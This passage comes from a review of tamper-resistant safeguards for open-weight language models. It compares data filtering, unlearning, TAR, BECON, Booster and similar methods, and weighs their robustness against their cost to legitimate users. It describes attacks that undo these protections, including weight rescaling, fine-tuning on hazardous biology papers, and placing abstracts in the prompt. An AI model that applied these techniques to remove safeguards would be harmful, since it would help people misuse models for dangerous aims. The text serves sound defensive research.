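| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5 | 42.7 |
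| Strong filter | 1 | 150 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Strong filter | 8 | 125 | 69.3 | 54.0 |

Rescaling the filtered model made it learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn them more slowly than the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the hazardous papers. An attacker can rescale a model in one pass over its weights, without any data.

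The paper's introduction concludes that the tamper resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is simply an artefact of how the weights were scaled, but the experiment doesn't establish this. An attacker would choose the fastest-learning version of either model, and the researchers tried a factor of 8 only on the filtered one. The unfiltered model might have learned faster with it too. On the questions held back from training, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind, although 100 questions provide only weak evidence either way. The attack was also short and used quiz questions, so it doesn't show that rescaling would help a model learn faster from 305 million tokens of papers. Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit the conclusion to these runs and describe filtering as potentially useful but not sufficient for a guarantee.

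### Can unlearning reach the same point?

If unlearning could remove knowledge completely, developers could get the benefits of filtering without training a new model. But the one-step example shows that even complete removal would not guarantee slow relearning. A small experiment by Rosati and colleagues shows how an attacker could exploit this.

They trained BERT-tiny to distinguish world news from business news, then removed this ability by making the model's internal activity for these articles resemble its activity for articles on other topics. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model took 252 steps on average to relearn the task. In one run, rescaling the query and key weights by a factor of 32 reduced the relearning time from 280 steps to 25.

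A copy of BERT-tiny that had never been trained to classify news learned the task in 75 steps, while a randomly initialised network had not learned it after 1,000. General pre-training was enough to make the task quick to learn, which is the main reason to doubt that filtering one subject out of the training data can withstand fine-tuning on that subject for long.

Some unlearning research tries to bring the model closer to one that never had the knowledge by changing the weights more. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses regularization, an added constraint on the weights, to move an unlearned model further from the original so that it resists relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes repeatedly averaging the model's weights with new random ones. After enough rounds the weights are effectively random, so an attacker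 has no head start over training from scratch. The model is also useless by then, so the method has to stop well short of that point or restore the capabilities it destroys.

A large distance between two models' weights is also poor evidence that knowledge is gone, because rescaling by a factor of 32 moves the weights a long way without changing what the model can do.

### What the attacker can supply

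An attacker can supply missing facts in the prompt instead of training a filtered model on them. O'Brien and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help write 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the right abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the abstract.

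O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who already has the right paper may gain little from a model that can read it. The harder part may be finding the right papers and combining them. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and that the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

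Fine-tuning on the missing material takes little computing power. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good data is the greater obstacle, because WMDP's questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. But the papers used in their attack came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so someone who only wants published biology could probably collect it for much less. Unpublished or truly dangerous methods would be harder to get.

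### Where filtering fits

A developer has to decide what to filter before pre-training, the most expensive part of building a model. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days to train on 128 H100 processors, and the contract for all the pre-training runs came to $476,000. These were small models, trained only until they reached about 50% on the biology questions. Casper and colleagues warn that a flaw in the filter may not become apparent until the end of a long run, when the only remedy is to retrain. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the filtering made little difference. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

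Filtering also seems to work better for removing specific knowledge than for preventing tendencies such as toxicity. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate than models trained with it, and they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is because a model can be toxic or willing to help with harmful requests without knowing anything precise. Facts about a pathogen are specific and appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can find most of them.

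O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the biology scores. They suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess better.

Filtering is harder for coding than for biology. Finding a flaw in a program to attack it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to fix it, so a filter can't remove one without the other. Removing only texts about hacking might not restrict a model much, because gpt-oss was limited in OpenAI's hacking tests mostly by a lack of general skills, which developers are trying to improve for other purposes.

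## What restriction costs legitimate users

Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting a model's weights with noise would make it fully resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and useless. Practical methods do less damage, but they still create problems for different people. The protected model may be less accurate for someone who runs it as released. It may also learn badly when someone fine-tunes it for a permitted task, especially one that resembles the restricted task. The developer has to pay for extra training and collect examples of the harmful task. Researchers mostly report the loss of accuracy, so there is less evidence about the other problems.

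### Accuracy on authorised data

In NTLBench, Hong and colleagues compared source accuracy under five protections with source accuracy under ordinary training on nine image datasets. The table gives percentages for four datasets and the average over all nine.

| Training | Digits | CIFAR-10 and STL-10 | VisDA | OfficeHome | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.7 | 88.2 | 86.8 | 66.4 | 83.0 |
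| NTL | 95.6 | 83.9 | 82.0 | 64.8 | 76.3 |
| CUTI-domain | 97.0 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 56.7 | 76.9 |
| H-NTL | 97.5 | 87.2 | 86.5 | 51.1 | 79.0 |
| SOPHON | 95.2 | 69.5 | 77.3 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| CUPI-domain | 96.7 | 86.0 | 84.6 | 11.6 | 69.6 |

On digits, no method lowers source accuracy by more than 2.5 points, but on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, SOPHON lowers it by almost 19. An honest user can recover much of that loss by fine-tuning. Training all of SOPHON's weights on a tenth of the source data raised source accuracy from 69.5% to 83.4%, but it also weakened the restriction, raising restricted accuracy from 24.8% to 32.2%. For the other four methods, this fine-tuning changed source accuracy by less than a point.

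The largest loss in the table is CUPI-domain's 55 points on OfficeHome. Several methods also lost heavily on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other pictures in 345 categories. Ordinary training reached 45.6% accuracy there, compared with 33.3% for H-NTL, 14.0% for CUTI-domain, 7.6% for NTL and 0.8% for CUPI-domain. The unprotected model classified only 9.9% of the restricted images correctly, so CUPI-domain lost 45 points of accuracy on permitted images to remove fewer than 10 points on restricted ones.

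The way Hong and colleagues chose each method's settings may partly explain this. They picked the settings with the best overall score, the average of source accuracy and the error rate on the restricted domain. A model that gets every image wrong scores 50. On DomainNet, CUPI-domain scores 50.3, H-NTL 65.6 and the unprotected model 67.9. Under this score, removing a point of restricted accuracy fully offsets losing a point of source accuracy. An owner who has to sell a working classifier would probably choose milder settings.

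### General ability in language models

Tamirisa and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to measure how TAR affects a model's general knowledge. They left out subjects related to the restricted one. The table gives percentage scores before any attack, with the unlearning method RMU for comparison.

| Restricted subject | Original model | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
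| Biology | 67.3 | 65.8 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 | 67.6 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 66.8 | 60.7 |

TAR lowered test scores by 10.6 points on average. Guessing gives 25% on this test, so the biology version lost about 30% of the original model's score above guessing. RMU never lowered scores by more than 1.5 points, which suggests that suppressing knowledge does little damage and that most of the damage comes from making the suppression hard to reverse. The version of TAR that protects refusals also made the model worse at conversation. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates replies out of ten, fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

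TAR lowered scores more on the harder MMLU-Pro test, by about 27 points. Hossain and colleagues traced eight of those points to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the scores of Llama-3-8B models from 38–46% to 7–9%. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten choices, so these models did no better than guessing. Attackers could still get responses from them with average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70 out of 1.

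Some of this damage is avoidable. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR on three models, choosing whichever settings best resisted a weak attack. They didn't select for general ability, but the loss of it shrank in five of six cases. For Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the loss fell from 14 points to 8. Results from the original papers' default settings therefore overstate the loss somewhat, at least for these two methods.

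### Fine-tuning for permitted tasks

A released model's benchmark score doesn't measure how well the model can learn from further training. SpecDef, the method in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, is the extreme case, because it barely changes benchmark scores but slows training on every kind of data. If a hospital fine-tuned a SpecDef model to summarise discharge letters, training would diverge just as it would for an attacker, unless the hospital first undid the protection.

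The condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues is meant to be selective, and their experiments give an idea of what is lost by making it so. They compared the full method with a version designed only to slow the harmful task, without sparing the permitted one. The table shows the factor by which each version multiplied the two condition numbers, where a larger factor means slower training.

| Model and harmful task | Slowing only: harmful | Slowing only: permitted | Full method: harmful | Full method: permitted |
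|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | 90.0 | 72.4 | 18.9 | 0.05 |
| ResNet18, Country211 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 3.3 | 0.40 |
| ViT, Country211 | 69.3 | 63.5 | 20.9 | 0.70 |

Without the term that protects the permitted task, training slows by nearly the same factor on the permitted and harmful tasks. Adding the term makes the permitted task easier than before, but removes most of the slowdown on the harmful task. For ResNet18, that slowdown falls from a factor of 20.7 to 3.3.

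Even for the full method, the evidence that it doesn't harm other tasks is weak. Zheng and colleagues define an immunized model as one that makes linear probing no harder on "other tasks", but they test only one other task. For the deep networks, that task is ImageNet classification, which the model was originally trained on. The method also directly adjusts the condition number for that task, so the test doesn't show how the model would perform on a third task that the loss doesn't include.

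The MLAC experiment by Henderson and colleagues has the same gap, since its only permitted task was one that the protection training had included.

A better test of trainability would use tasks that the protection was not built with. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends tasks that language models do badly without further training, such as turning text into structured data. If the model can already do the task, a high score after training is not evidence that it learned anything.

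Nguyen and colleagues come closer to this than most. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with and without BECON on three harmless tasks and also measured general ability. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Without BECON | With BECON |
|---|---|---|
| **As released** | | |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 45.7 | 45.1 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 38.9 | 42.5 |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 76.3 | 71.7 |
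| HellaSwag, likely continuations | 59.0 | 55.3 |
| **After harmless fine-tuning** | | |
| SST2, sentiment of film reviews | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| AGNews, topics of news articles | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 18.2 | 16.0 |

The restriction had little effect on accuracy in the two classification tasks. Accuracy in mathematics, the only one of the three tasks that requires several steps of reasoning, fell by 2.2 points, or about an eighth of the score. These are final accuracies, so they do not measure whether the model learned more slowly.

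BECON does worse on mathematics than the base model, as the table shows, so a user who would otherwise have had the base model loses something. However, when Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned BECON and a model that had gone through ordinary safety training on the same kind of clean mathematics data, BECON scored 16.0% and the other model 12.2%. A developer who would have done safety training anyway therefore loses nothing on mathematics by switching to BECON. BECON also outperformed ordinary safety training with Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B, although in those tests a fifth of the user's data was harmful.

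### Work close to the restricted subject

Restriction is most likely to hurt legitimate users whose work relies on the same knowledge as the misuse. Sentiment, news and mathematics tasks have little in common with weapons development, but a vaccine researcher may want a model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape antibodies, in order to design a vaccine that works against them. Someone trying to make a virus more dangerous would want the same predictions. Both would train the model on similar papers, and a model that learns well from one set will tend to learn well from the other.

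Suppose that, in the two-feature example from the discussion of condition numbers, pathogen data has a variance of 100 along the first feature and 1 along the second, vaccine data has 90 and 1.1, and unrelated legal data has 1 and 100. The developer shrinks the second feature to a tenth of its size, which divides its variance by 100. The condition number rises from 100 to 10,000 for the pathogen data and from about 82 to about 8,200 for the vaccine data, but falls from 100 to 1 for the legal data. A developer who tested only the legal task would conclude that the protection had made permitted training easier, even though vaccine researchers faced the same hundredfold increase as the attacker.

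TAR's main measure of general ability leaves out the MMLU subjects related to the restricted one. The biology model's score of 54.7% therefore doesn't measure any damage to ordinary biology, where one would expect the most.

TAR's own attack results give indirect evidence of such damage. Most of the biology attacks trained on passages about cellular biology, which has the same effect on the weights whether an attacker or a vaccine researcher does it. One such attack made no progress in 1,000 steps. That was a success for the defence, but a legitimate biologist using the same data and settings would have made no progress either. At least for fine-tuning on this kind of text, the results that measure TAR's resistance to attack also measure how much it hinders biologists.

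SEAM, which Kuo and colleagues describe as making harmful fine-tuning backfire, could be worse for legitimate users. If a toxicologist's data produced gradients similar to those of the harmful examples, the model could lose general ability during training, and the toxicologist might not know why.

Narrower restrictions are possible in some settings. SOPHON's label-specific loss can block adaptation to one classification task on a set of photographs while still allowing others, because tasks that share inputs can have different answers. But a vaccine researcher and an attacker may need much the same answers from the same inputs, and no choice of loss can separate two tasks when both the inputs and the answers match. Aiming the curvature at harmful data has the same limitation.

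### Choosing what to block, and collecting examples of it

In all these methods, the developer decides where the restricted domain ends. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a value judgement that can encode biases, and call for a range of perspectives. They also note that standard model licences already list forbidden uses. A developer can grant an exception to a licence, but a block in the weights applies to everyone who downloads them, including people with a good reason to do the restricted task.

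One experiment in restricting adaptation blocked a model from inferring gender from biographies, which could also hinder legitimate users. The dataset comes from research on bias, and someone checking whether a recruitment system treats women's biographies differently may need to infer gender where nobody has recorded it.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns that a definition of harm may favour some groups at the expense of others. It also suggests extending immunization to areas that are risky but not plainly harmful, such as health, law, finance and military uses. The first three have many legitimate users, so a misplaced boundary there would affect far more people than one around nerve agents. Developers may also have a legal reason to restrict broadly. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a developer whose model is easy to adapt for critical harm could be liable for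 failing to take reasonable care. A developer is much less likely to be sued over useful work that a restriction prevented.

To block a task, the developer usually needs data on it. Henderson and colleagues mention the risk of collecting this data in one place and the effect on the people who read and label it. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests keeping the datasets private, using already public material, or developing methods on harmless stand-ins. If the data is private, though, outsiders can't check what the developer decided to block.

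Methods that need less harmful data tend to be less selective. SpecDef needs none and slows all training. The condition-number method needs harmful inputs but no answers, and it slows every task that uses those inputs. RepNoise and SEAM need harmful questions paired with harmful answers, the same kind of dataset an attacker would want.

The amount of computation varies even more. SpecDef takes seconds, while TAR takes tens of thousands of simulated training steps. BECON falls in between, with two extra backward passes per training step for its curvature terms. A developer has to repeat the computation for each new version of a model and for every trial needed to find good settings.

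### Booster and BECON compared

Protection and adaptability are best judged together, on the same model and data. Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON this way, along with Booster, which also trains the model so that a small step of harmful training has little effect. In their test, a user sends 1,000 examples, mostly mathematics problems and the rest harmful, to a service that fine-tunes Llama-2-7B. The table gives the percentage of malicious questions that the model answers harmfully after fine-tuning, followed by the percentage of mathematics problems it solves.

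| Harmful share of the user's data | Ordinary safety training | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 / 12.2 | 1.4 / 16.5 | 1.9 / 16.0 |
| 5% | 10.7 / 11.8 | 1.8 / 16.0 | 2.0 / 16.1 |
| 10% | 15.6 / 11.4 | 2.9 / 16.5 | 2.2 / 15.1 |
| 20% | 23.9 / 10.9 | 9.1 / 16.4 | 3.7 / 15.4 |
| 25% | 27.9 / 10.5 | 13.5 / 15.7 | 7.1 / 15.6 |

Both defences beat ordinary safety training on both counts in every row. Booster does slightly better with clean data, and BECON does much better once a fifth of the data is harmful. The better choice for the service depends on its customers. If some send clean data and the rest send data that is 25% harmful, BECON produces fewer harmful answers overall once the second group exceeds about 7% of customers. Below that, Booster's lead is so small that it hardly matters. Booster gives about three fewer harmful answers out of 699 with clean data, while BECON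 gives about 45 fewer when 25% of the data is harmful.

The tradeoff is different for a released model because an attacker can train it on purely harmful data for as long as necessary. After 100 training passes, 52.5% of BECON's answers were harmful, compared with 54.9% for TAR and 55.8% for RepNoise. Hossain and colleagues found that Booster's average harmfulness under malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. With BECON, every user of the released model would get the lower scores in science and mathematics in return for protection only against attackers who train briefly and at low learning rates.
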